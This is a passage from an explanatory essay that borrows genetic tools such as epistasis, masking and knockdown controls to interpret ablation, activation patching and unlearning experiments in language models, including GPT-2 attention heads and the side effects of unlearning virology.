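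Essential genes, which yeast can't live without, had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes. The researchers couldn't delete essential genes, so they mostly used versions that work poorly at raised temperatures. This affected whether the interactions were positive or negative. When they deleted two nonessential genes from the same protein complex, the double mutant often grew about as well as the single mutants, which is a positive interaction. But 63 percent of pairs from the same essential complex interacted negatively. If one deletion already disables a complex, a second does no further damage to it, whereas two partial defects can reduce a complex's function below what the cell needs.

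A negative interaction therefore does not prove that two genes can back each other up. Likewise, if a researcher halves the output of two attention heads in the same mechanism of a network, the joint damage may exceed the sum of the separate effects even if neither head can do the other's job.

A gene's whole pattern of interactions is more informative than any single interaction. Genes that work together tend to interact with the same partners, and Costanzo and colleagues used this to find a role for an essential gene that nobody had characterised. Its pattern resembled those of genes that trim and finish the ends of RNA molecules, and a mutant strain made mistakes in that process. The researchers also scored pleiotropy by checking whether a gene's pattern overlapped with those of genes in many unrelated processes. The same analysis would be feasible for GPT-2 small without large-scale automation,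 because its 144 attention heads form only 10,296 pairs.

But growth is a single trait, and an interaction can differ from trait to trait, as it does between the colour of a Labrador's coat and the colour of its nose. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes a study that measured gene activity across the genome in yeast strains lacking one or two signalling enzymes. The most common interaction was "mixed epistasis", in which different groups of genes responded differently to the same double deletion. Similarly, the effects of two ablations might add up for a model's medical knowledge but interact strongly for its arithmetic, so a researcher has to measure the interaction separately for each ability.

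### Putting genes in order

Masking can show which of two genes acts first. Leon Avery and Steven Wasserman set out the logic in *Ordering Gene Function* (1992).

In the worm *C. elegans*, animals with one X chromosome normally become males and those with two become hermaphrodites. Losing the gene *her-1* turns the would-be males into hermaphrodites, and losing *tra-1* turns the would-be hermaphrodites into males. Worms that lack both genes are male, so the loss of *tra-1* masks the loss of *her-1*. This happens because *her-1* acts earlier, by controlling *tra-1*, so losing *her-1* makes no difference when *tra-1* is also missing.

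The masking gene can also be the earlier one. Certain worm cells die on schedule, which requires *ced-3*, and their neighbours then clear away the corpses, which requires *ced-1*. Worms lacking only *ced-1* accumulate corpses, but those lacking both genes have none because the cells never died.

Avery and Wasserman tell these cases apart by the signals under which the two mutations have their effects. The masking gene acts later if the signals are opposite, as with one X chromosome and two, and earlier if the signal is the same, as in the cells due to die.

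The rule assumes that each gene is either on or off, and that the signal and the two genes alone determine the outcome. It can fail if a mutation leaves a gene partly active, since a weakened signal may still get through. It can also fail if the genes act in parallel or if a later gene feeds back on an earlier one. If both single mutants look the same, the double mutant cannot show which mutation masks the other.

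In a transformer, layer 7 runs before layer 9, but a particular head in layer 9 may or may not use what a head in layer 7 has written. Ablating both heads can help determine whether it does. If the later head depends entirely on the earlier one for some task, ablating both should do little more harm to that task than ablating the earlier one alone.

### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two mutations count as interacting can depend on the formula for the expected result. Mani and colleagues compared four formulas that yeast and population geneticists had used. The table applies each to the same invented strains, with single mutants at 0.8 and 0.7 and a double mutant at 0.53.

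| Definition | Formula for expected fitness | Expected fitness | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min | The lower of W_x and W_y | 0.70 | −0.17 |
| Product | W_x · W_y | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| Log | log₂[(2^W_x − 1)(2^W_y − 1) + 1] | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Additive | W_x + W_y − 1 | 0.50 | +0.03 |

For the same strains and growth rates, the interaction is negative by three formulas and positive by the fourth. Under the Min definition, the masking in the earlier example would count as no interaction.

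The choice of definition affected published results. One yeast study had reported 63 weak negative interactions among genes that a second study also tested. Mani and colleagues analysed the second study's measurements and confirmed 53 of the 63 with the Min definition, but only 21 with the Product definition. At the time, 52 percent of the 13,901 negative interactions in a major yeast database rested entirely on studies that used Min.

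Networks have the same problem. Suppose a model must choose between only two words, "Mary" and "John", and the logit for "Mary" is 4 higher. The probability of "Mary" is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. Now suppose that two ablations each lower this difference in logits by 2.

| State of the model | Logit margin | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 0.982 |
| Either ablation alone | 2 | 0.881 |
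| Both ablations | 0 | 0.500 |

The effects on the logit margin add exactly, but the effects on the probability do not. Each ablation alone lowers the probability by 0.101, for a sum of 0.202, while both together lower it by 0.482. A researcher looking only at probabilities would find a strong negative interaction and might start searching for a backup that does not exist. This happens because the curve that converts logits into probabilities is nearly flat at a margin of 4 and much steeper near zero.

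Measuring accuracy distorts the results even more. If each ablation lowered the margin by 2.5, either one alone would leave a margin of 1.5, and the model would still choose "Mary". Both together would leave a margin of −1, and it would choose "John". On a test that only marks answers right or wrong, this looks like synthetic lethality. Developers check for side effects with multiple-choice exams that are scored this way, so two removals that each seem to leave medical knowledge intact could together sharply lower the medical score, even if their effects on the logits add.

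Mani and colleagues reasoned that most pairs of genes have unrelated functions, so a good definition should give most pairs an ε close to zero. The pairs that do interact should often have related functions. The Product and Log definitions, which are almost identical for harmful mutations, generally did best by this criterion. A network researcher could choose a scale similarly, by ablating random pairs of components and finding the measure on which their effects most often add. Logits are a good first candidate because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Mani and colleagues also recommend publishing the raw growth measurements so that others can apply a different definition, and publishing raw logits would serve the same purpose.

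Some interactions don't depend on the scale of measurement. If a removal lowers the margin in the intact model but raises it after another removal, it changes the probability in the same directions. No rescaling that keeps the order of the values can make these opposite effects equal.

### The interaction inside activation patching

Counterfactual ablation is one form of activation patching, which researchers can do in either direction. They can run the original sentence and swap in the component's value from an edited one, or run the edited sentence and restore the component's original value. Both are standard ways to measure how much a component matters, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that they measure different things.

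Let Y be the logit margin. Its first argument gives the sentence the rest of the model receives, and its second gives the sentence that supplies the component's activation:

swapping effect = Y(original, original) − Y(original, edited)

restoring effect = Y(edited, original) − Y(edited, edited)

interaction = swapping effect − restoring effect

The swapping effect is called the natural indirect effect, and the restoring effect is called the pure indirect effect. The interaction has the same form as epistasis on an additive scale, with the rest of the model in place of the second gene.

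Restoring a head's activation and swapping it out can give very different results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, each paired with an edited version that used different names and repeated none. Restoring the original activation of name mover 9.9 in the edited sentence raised the margin by 2.58, more than for any other head, but swapping it out of the original sentence lowered the margin by only 0.29, which ranked the head twelfth. For head 5.5, which helps to detect the repeated name, restoring the activation raised the margin by only 0.02, because the edited sentence had no repeated name to detect, while swapping it out lowered the margin by 1.08. A researcher using only one of these measures would have overlooked some heads that the other ranked near the top.

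Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (greatest curvature)

Here δ_M is how far the patch moves the component's output, and δ_B is how far the edit moves the other signals that enter the residual stream alongside it. The curvature is how sharply the later layers' response bends in the region between the two sentences.

A toy model with one number in its stream shows why all three matter. Suppose the component adds either 0 or 1 to the stream, other signals add to it too, and the output is the square of the total. If the other signals add nothing, the component raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. If they add 1, it raises the output from 1 to 4, an effect of 3, so the interaction is 2. If they add 2, the effect is 5 and the interaction is 4. If the output were instead linear, such as three times the total, the component's effect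 would always be 3 and there would be no interaction.

The two measures agreed when the edit was small. In GPT-2 small, their rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the edit only changed a word from singular to plural, and 0.919 on the indirect-object task when the edit swapped the two names. With new names, the correlation dropped to 0.51. It was 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL for a task that requires naming a later year than the one in the prompt. When the correlation is this low, a list of the "most important heads" means very little unless it states the direction of patching.

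Researchers often check their methods on small transformers whose weights a compiler has written to carry out a known program, but these models may hide the problem. The compiler keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, a cleaner separation than in trained models, so the interaction was practically zero throughout 99 of the 129 models in one such collection.

### When removing more does less damage

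*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that swapping out the 26 heads of the known indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while swapping out all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The larger swap did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain the difference in averages.

The other 118 heads account for the difference. Ablating them lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they were helping, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Switching from logits to probabilities would not remove this reversal. It is also misleading to ask whether these heads support the task, since the answer depends on which other heads are working.

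The effect of removing a single head can also change sign. Head 10.7 normally works against the right name, and swapping it out raised the margin by 1.25. Once the main name movers were gone, swapping it out lowered the margin by 0.27. Ablating just one S-inhibition head, 8.6, halved head 10.7's harmful effect.

Other pairs behaved like genes in a single pathway. The S-inhibition heads rely on earlier heads that locate the repeated name. In all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of those earlier heads, removing either head had less effect once the other was gone, a pattern geneticists would call a positive interaction.

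The known backup heads did not all respond alike when the main name movers were ablated. Head 10.2 became six times as important, but heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had almost the same effect as before. Gong and colleagues, who recovered the backups as a group, measured the change in all the logits, not only in the margin between the two names, so the two studies need not agree on every head.

### What one patch at a time can miss

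In the examples so far, researchers ran the joint ablation. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask how much a researcher could learn without it.

Suppose head A feeds head B, and each writes a single number. B always writes twice what A writes, and on the original sentence A writes 1 and B writes 2. Now suppose the model's output contains the term

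(a − 1)(b − 2a)

If the researcher patches A to 3, B recomputes and writes 6, so the second bracket is zero. If the researcher patches B to 5, A still writes 1, so the first bracket is zero. Neither experiment can detect the term, whatever value the researcher chooses. Patching A to 3 and B to 5 together makes the term 2 × (−1) = −2. Two models that differ only by this term would therefore respond identically to patching A or B alone, but differently to this joint patch.

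Kadu and colleagues calculate how many such terms there are when every connection is a straight line, as it is here. If the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in two heads' values, it has 10 adjustable coefficients, and single patches can determine only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30 percent of the possibilities undetected. With five heads there are 56 coefficients and 16 detectable combinations, so 71.4 percent go undetected. Fewer terms go undetected when the connections are curved. With a normalisation step, only terms of degree 5 or more can go undetected, and with a softmax, the function that sets attention weights, none can.

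In all 185 runs on real networks (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion weights), single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic possibilities, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection made hardest to see was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both places at once.

They then directly measured an interaction between S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. They fixed the name mover's output at chosen values and checked whether its effect on the margin changed when they also replaced the S-inhibition head's output. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.6 percent of its typical size, though the largest change within a run was typically about 17 percent. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the changes stayed within the size limits they had set in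 advance. They still call the result exploratory because they couldn't establish whether these pairs interacted more than pairs with no known role in the task, whose interactions were mostly too close to the computer's rounding error.

This near-additivity doesn't contradict the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. When they replaced one head, the later heads could recompute. Kadu and colleagues held the name mover's output fixed, so the S-inhibition heads couldn't change which name it copied, which is thought to be the main way they work. Both results would fit if heads interact mostly by changing what later heads output, and the final outputs then combine almost like a sum. So far the direct evidence covers one kind of head pair in one small model.

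### Removing three or more parts

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tried triple ablations in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells instead of on text. The study picked eight sets of three features, mostly with related biological meanings, and ablated them singly, in pairs and all together. For each set it divided the joint effect by the sum of the single effects:

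R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

Each d is the change in a later feature, divided by how much that feature varies between cells. If the effects added, R would be 1. R averaged about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Only 7 of the 5,000 later features that responded were affected more by the joint ablation than by the three single ablations added together.

Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. "Redundancy" is a confusing word here, because when components back each other up, removing them together usually does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as it did for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Geneticists expect a joint effect smaller than the sum when genes act in the same pathway, and each set of features in this study came from layers 0, 5 and 11. Ablating the layer 0 feature may already have weakened the later ones, leaving less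 for the other ablations to remove.

The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 also doesn't by itself show a three-way interaction. If every pair has a ratio of 0.74 and there is no three-way interaction, the triple should have a ratio of 3 × 0.74 × 2/3 − 1, or 0.48. The measured ratio was 0.59, so the triple ablations did somewhat more damage than the pairs alone would predict. Neither reading is secure, because there were eight sets of features and the effects were measured in units that may not add even for unrelated features.

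In a small enough network, a researcher can sample combinations of any number of removals. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a compact network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They first removed its neurons one at a time, then its connections. Cutting the loop from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet the network had played about as well as before when they removed neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections, including the loop.

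Neuron 0 represents doing nothing. An input keeps pushing it to become active, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, the neuron eventually dominates the others and the player freezes. The loop is essential only because it counteracts that input, so cutting both does little harm. Removing the neuron itself also makes the loop unnecessary. Neuroscientists call the same pattern in brain injuries the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly or wholly restores the function lost to the first.

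To allow for such cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged the effect of removing each part over many combinations of other removals. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Suppose a network scores 100 if it has either of two parts and 0 if it has neither. Removing either part alone doesn't change the score, so both would look useless in a study of single removals. But removing the second part after the first lowers the score by 100. Each part is removed second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

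The averages gave a different ranking from single removals. Neuron 0 came first, and the input that activates it had a negative value, meaning that this input made the network play worse on average. The method has two drawbacks for studying side effects. First, an average over many damaged networks may not match what happens in any one of them. For example, removing neuron 0 from the intact network did almost no harm, even though it ranked first. Second, the number of combinations doubles with every added part. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so a researcher has to sample a tiny fraction of them or decide beforehand which heads to remove together.

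## The inference from broad damage to a shared representation

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn virology and finds that it has also become worse at chemistry. It is tempting to conclude that the model used some of the same structure for both subjects. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The intervention removed the target, here the model's knowledge of virology.
2. It removed nothing else.
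3. The absence of that knowledge did the harm, and not a signal that the intervention inserted.
4. The damaged ability used the removed structure directly, and not through another ability.
5. The damage looks broad because it is broad, and not because of the choice of tests or the scale of measurement.

Any of these can be false without changing the scores that prompted the argument, so the developer has to test each one separately. Geneticists have a test for each, and most of those tests have a version that works for language models.

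### Whether the target is gone

If the model still has its knowledge of virology, losing that knowledge can't be what made it worse at chemistry. A low score on virology questions is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

*ShadowBench* (2026) checks this by asking about things associated with a target as well as asking about the target by name. It tested Qwen3-8B after NPO with a penalty for changing other predictions. The match between the model's direct answers and the reference answers fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still got 64.9 percent of the indirect questions right, from a set that the original model had answered perfectly. Qwen had therefore kept much of the target knowledge despite the drop in its direct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got only 35 percent of the indirect questions right, but its accuracy on a set of sanity-check questions also fell from 100 to 36.5 percent.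 Because Llama had lost so much else, its failures on the indirect questions are weak evidence that it had lost the target knowledge in particular.

Geneticists try to confirm that a mutation is a true null, but this can be hard. According to *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017), very few zebrafish lines have the large deletions that the classical test needs, and suitable antibodies for detecting leftover protein usually don't exist.

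Fast recovery on retraining suggests that a language model still had the knowledge, but the model also learns from the retraining examples. *SHRED* (2026) controls for this by giving the same 40 examples to a model that never trained on the forget set. Any gain in that model must come from the examples alone.

### Whether anything else was removed

If the intervention also damaged structure that only chemistry uses, chemistry would suffer even if it shared nothing with virology. Geneticists check for this kind of error with a rescue experiment, in which they put back only what they meant to remove. After a morpholino knockdown, they can inject RNA from the same gene without the stretch the morpholino binds, so the morpholino can't block it. If the defect disappears, Stainier and colleagues recommend repeating the injection with RNA that doesn't encode a working protein, in case injecting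 any RNA helps. A successful rescue is good evidence but not conclusive, since Law and Sargent's false *pak4* phenotype had passed a rescue test.

Restoring an ablated activation undoes the entire intervention, including any artifacts, so it is not a rescue in this sense. After unlearning, a researcher could come closer to a rescue by returning only the weights that store virology to their original values. If chemistry recovered, the damage must have involved those weights. As a control, the researcher would also need to restore an equal number of other altered weights, just as geneticists inject the useless RNA. The experiment is most practical in models with planted knowledge, where the researcher knows which weights to restore.

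Another check is to remove something unrelated that causes a similar amount of disturbance, as Gong and colleagues did when they tested whether backup heads respond to any comparable loss. The developer could make separate copies of the model unlearn poetry, tax law and football, using settings that move the weights as far as the virology run did. If chemistry drops by about 6 points every time, it is probably just fragile rather than tied to virology.

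This control can't detect an error that occurs only in the virology run. Zebrafish researchers inject a standard control morpholino to find out how much the injection delays development, but Stainier and colleagues warn that it can't show whether the experimental morpholino is specific. Similarly, a model that has unlearned poetry won't have learned to fail whenever a question names a virus, so testing it can't show whether the virology model has.

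### Absence or an inserted signal

Chemistry performance might also drop because something the algorithm added, such as RMU's random vector, disrupts later layers. Geneticists guard against a similar problem by comparing independent alleles, mutations that disable the same gene in different ways. If a small deletion, an early stop signal and a disrupted promoter all cause the same defect, the loss of the gene is the most likely cause, since the mutations have little else in common.

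The counterpart is to remove one body of knowledge by several methods and look for the side effects they share. Su and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They found that the features that best predicted damage were much the same for their three unlearning algorithms, and concluded that the damage partly reflects a connection that existed before unlearning.

That is evidence against the idea that the harm is arbitrary and different for each algorithm. But all three algorithms worked by changing the model's predictions on the same passages, so they may share a flaw. A developer would learn more from methods with less in common, such as gradient ascent, RMU with several different random vectors, and training without the material.

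### Direct and indirect use

A model's answers to chemistry questions may depend on its knowledge of viruses even if the two kinds of knowledge share no structure. For example, explaining why soap destroys some viruses requires knowing that those viruses have a fatty envelope. A model that has lost this fact may fail the question even though its knowledge of chemistry is intact. The simplest way to test for this is to state the missing fact in the prompt, as with the question about Dallas and Austin.

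Geneticists can also use a separation-of-function allele, a mutation that removes one of a gene's functions and leaves another intact. In principle, a mutation could stop albumin from binding fatty acids without affecting its role in oxidizing nitric oxide. Such an allele would be much harder to find for *HIS7*, because the yeast enzyme it encodes has a single catalytic activity.

A network researcher could look for an edit that removes virology and spares chemistry. If the edited model truly lacked the virology knowledge but still answered the chemistry questions, the model's chemistry answers could not have depended on its virology knowledge. The damage in the original experiment would then need another explanation, either shared structure or an artifact.

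A successful separation doesn't rule out shared structure. Llama's "John" neuron contributes to answers about both a password cracker and a Gospel. An edit to its input weights might separate the two uses by stopping the neuron from responding to questions about password cracking while preserving its contribution to answers about the Gospel. Failure to find such an edit is even weaker evidence about whether the structure is shared, because the editing method may be too crude.

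### Tests and doses

The choice of tests can make damage look narrower or broader than it is. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that MMLU, even when restricted to the relevant subjects, missed severe losses on harmless questions close to the forgotten material. Conversely, scores on medicine, nutrition and anatomy exams might all drop because the exams contain similar questions, and a developer who counted three damaged abilities would be counting one loss three times. Developers should choose the tests before seeing any results and group those whose scores usually move together.

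The strength of the intervention matters too. For any morpholino, Stainier and colleagues call for a dose-response curve, with extra caution if it takes more than 5 nanograms to produce an effect. Unlearning studies can similarly compare side effects at equal forgetting, preferably at several levels. Wybitul and colleagues did this in their experiment on entanglement. Weighted gradient ascent damaged retained knowledge most in the model with ordinary training at every level of forgetting, so the result doesn't depend on the level they chose for their headline comparison.

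They also limited the dose by stopping a run once the loss on biology exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles by more than a small margin. They regard any further rise as degradation rather than forgetting. This limit is sensible because a model that predicts biology much worse than one trained without it has acquired a new defect.

It is best to check each dose on both logits and accuracy, since effects that add on one scale can appear to interact on the other. A smooth dose-response curve doesn't prove the target is responsible, because an off-target effect can also grow with the dose.

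### Knockdown in flies that already lack the gene

The strongest of these controls is to apply the knockdown to an animal that doesn't have the gene. The reagent then has nothing to knock down, so any harm beyond what the mutation causes must be off-target.

Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, used this control on the fruit fly gene *Pinkman* (*pkm*). They suspected that *pkm* and a related gene, *Wallflower*, coded for enzymes that attach phosphate to the hormones that control moulting. Flies with large deletions in *pkm* developed normally. Flies that lacked both genes did too, so *Wallflower* wasn't compensating for the loss of *pkm*.

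Knockdowns gave different results. Scanlan and Robin used RNA interference, in which the fly makes double-stranded RNA that causes its cells to destroy the target gene's RNA. None of their three constructs for *pkm* stopped development at 25 °C. At 29 °C, which should strengthen the knockdown, one killed some flies before adulthood. When they added a gene that strengthens the knockdown further, all three significantly reduced survival. With two of them, some adults emerged but fell into their soft food and couldn't get out.

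Many flies also fell into their food when the researchers used CRISPR to disable *pkm* in body tissues during development. Their limbs were uncoordinated, a defect that flies born without the gene didn't have.

By the usual standards, this was fairly good evidence that flies need *pkm*. Three constructs and a second method had all caused harm, some of it very similar, and the constructs caused more harm at higher doses. The healthy mutants could have been compensating for the missing gene, as zebrafish without *egfl7* do.

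To find out, Scanlan and Robin ran one of the knockdowns in flies that already lacked *pkm*. The gene is on the X chromosome, which a male inherits only from his mother. They bred females with the knockdown construct and either a normal or a deleted *pkm*, then mated them with males carrying a genetic switch that activates the construct. About half the offspring inherited the switch. The researchers counted how many of the surviving adults had it.

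If the mutants were compensating for the loss of *pkm*, the knockdown should not have harmed them. It should have killed as many flies with or without *pkm* if it was affecting something else. The odds that a surviving adult had the active knockdown were 1.67 times as high in one mutant line as in flies with the normal gene, and 1.02 times as high in a second line. Neither figure differed significantly from 1, and Scanlan and Robin concluded that the deaths were probably off-target.

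The conclusion is reasonable, though the experiment wasn't very precise. The confidence interval for the first line ran from 0.94 to 3.0, so the mutation might have offered some protection. The daughters had a normal copy of the gene from their father, so only the sons lacked it completely, which would have made any protection harder to see. The researchers also tested only one of the three constructs this way.

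The zebrafish *egfl7* experiment had the opposite result, and the mutants largely resisted the knockdown. Stainier and colleagues give a rule for both outcomes. If the morpholino causes additional defects in a null mutant, those defects are off-target by definition. If a defect that the morpholino causes in normal embryos is absent or much weaker in the mutant, the mutant may be compensating.

A variant of the control leaves the gene working but prevents the reagent from acting on it. In *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020) made small mutations at the site where the morpholino attaches, in a part of the gene that doesn't code for protein. If the morpholino still causes the defect in these fish, it must be acting on something else. In a model with planted knowledge, a researcher could freeze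 the weights that store the target and run the unlearning algorithm on the rest. Any side effects would then have to come from changes to the other weights.

### The same control in language models

For a language model, the equivalent control is to run the same unlearning algorithm, with the same texts and settings, on a model that never learned virology. Researchers rarely use this control to study side effects. They usually compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has had no unlearning, as Dolgova and Stich do. Running the algorithm on the retrained model too would show how much harm the procedure does when there is nothing to remove.

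Similar controls exist for other purposes. *SHRED* used one to study relearning. Boglioni and colleagues used a control model with no knowledge planted in the chosen weights to help judge which weight changes were specific to the target.

The closest published test of side effects comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*. They trained a model on the answers to ten questions about each of 20 fictional authors and held out the answers to five more questions about each. In one run, they used gradient ascent to make the model forget five of the ten learned answers. In another, the forget set also included the five held-out answers. The table gives the average probability of the right answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

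| Facts tested | Before | After forgetting learned facts | After adding never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Other learned facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other fictional authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The two runs removed the learned facts to almost the same extent, but the run that also targeted facts the model didn't know did much more damage to the model's other knowledge. The model didn't have those added facts to lose, so their absence can't explain the extra damage. The extra damage looks smaller when measured by the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones. For other fictional authors, this overlap fell from 0.991 to 0.640 without the added facts and to 0.609 with them.

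The table also shows why a baseline is necessary. When the model forgot only learned facts, the probability of other answers about the same authors fell from 0.996 to 0.624. The probability of answers about different authors, shown in the last row, fell almost as far. Without that row, a researcher might take the first drop as evidence that the model stores all the facts about an author together.

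The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues treated with circuit breaking come closer to the full control. EleutherAI's web page for one of the models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores with and without circuit breaking. The table below shows how much each model's scores changed after circuit breaking, in percentage points. The last column averages MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

| Training data | Hazardous biology | MMLU | HellaSwag | General average |
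|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | −13.5 | −1.3 | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| Strong filter | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.9 | −2.9 |
| Weak filter | −8.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

After circuit breaking, both filtered models lost more than twice as many points on MMLU as the unfiltered one. If the general damage came from losing hazardous knowledge, the unfiltered model should have lost the most, because it had the most hazardous knowledge to remove. Most of the damage to general abilities therefore probably came from circuit breaking itself. A version of circuit breaking that also trains the model against simulated attacks slightly raised the general average in all three models.

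These filtered models are imperfect nulls because they still scored 9 to 10 points above guessing on hazardous biology before circuit breaking, so they had some knowledge to lose. The comparison also includes only one model of each kind, and broad exams are a poor substitute for tests of neighbouring subjects such as chemistry.

The control is probably rare partly because it is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. But EleutherAI has released the models, so other researchers can run unlearning algorithms on them without training their own. The control is even cheaper with invented facts, since a researcher can leave some of them out of a short round of training.

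The control has a weakness that the fly experiment largely avoids. The knockdown construct is the same whether or not the fly has *pkm*, but an unlearning algorithm's updates depend on the model it is changing. Under gradient ascent, the push on the right token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a model that knows the answer gives it a probability of 0.99 and a model that doesn't know it gives 0.1, the push is 90 times as strong on the second model. The same run can therefore push much harder on the model that never learned the subject. Kim and colleagues found that the updates for never-learned facts also overlapped much more with those for the facts to be kept.

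A stopping rule can cause the opposite problem. If the developer stops a run when the model reaches a set level of ignorance, a model that starts at that level will hardly change, and the control will make the algorithm look harmless. It is safer to run both models for a fixed number of steps, measure how far their weights and activations move, and repeat the comparison at several strengths.

### A hypothetical subtraction

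In a hypothetical example, two models each score 70 percent on a chemistry exam, but only one has learned virology. A developer applies the same virology unlearning run to both.

| Model | Chemistry before | Chemistry after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned virology | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Never learned virology | 70 | 65 | 5 |

Without the second model, the developer might have attributed all 6 points to structure shared by virology and chemistry. The control suggests that the run would have removed about 5 of those points anyway. Only the remaining point seems to depend on the model having learned virology, and even that could be an indirect effect if some chemistry questions require facts about viruses.

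A one-point difference is also very small. On a 300-question exam it is three questions, and a score near 65 percent has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but the developer would still need several training runs of each model to take the difference seriously.

Subtracting 5 from 6 assumes that the harm from the procedure and the harm from losing virology add, which they may not. Suppose that losing virology alone would make the model fail 3 percent of the chemistry questions, and that the procedure would have made it fail two thirds of those anyway. The total loss would be 5 + 3 − 2, or 6 points. The subtraction would then attribute 1 point to the loss of virology, when the true figure is 3.

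The subtraction can also err in the other direction. Losing virology might do no harm to an otherwise undamaged model, but make a few right answers wrong in a model that the unlearning procedure has already weakened. The subtraction would again give 1 point, although losing virology alone would have no effect. Both cases are forms of epistasis, with the unlearning procedure in place of the second mutation.

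The scores before unlearning offer a partial check. The model that never learned virology started with the same chemistry score as the ordinary model, so the lack of virology hadn't lowered its score. If the effects added and both models had learned chemistry in the same way, the ordinary model should have lost 5 points, not 6. The extra point could come from chance, an unequal dose, or an interaction between the effects. It could also arise because the model without virology learned chemistry without the structure that the ordinary model uses for both subjects. Chemistry scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

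### Which test to use

The table lists common observations after a model has unlearned virology. For each one, it gives an alternative to the shared-representation explanation and the test most likely to decide between the two.

| Observation | Rival explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails virology questions and gets worse at chemistry | It still has the virology knowledge but can't express it | Ask indirect questions, and retrain briefly alongside a model that never learned virology |
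| Chemistry drops under one algorithm | The algorithm damaged structure that only chemistry uses | Apply the same run to a model that never learned virology |
| Chemistry drops under several similar algorithms | The algorithms share a flaw | Add a removal method that works differently, and run each algorithm on the never-trained model |
| Chemistry drops with some of RMU's random vectors and not others | Later layers react to the inserted vector | Repeat with many vectors and keep only the side effects that recur |
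| The failed chemistry questions mention viruses | The words trigger the failure | Reword those questions, and add the same words to questions the model gets right |
| The failed chemistry questions require a fact about viruses | Chemistry needs the missing fact, not the same structure | State the fact in the prompt |
| Chemistry drops after almost any unlearning | Chemistry is fragile | Unlearn unrelated subjects with equal severity |
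| Scores drop on many exams | The exams test much the same thing | Group exams whose scores move together, using a list fixed in advance |
| Chemistry drops suddenly at a high dose | Answers cross a threshold, or the model is breaking down generally | Measure logits at several doses and compare at equal forgetting |
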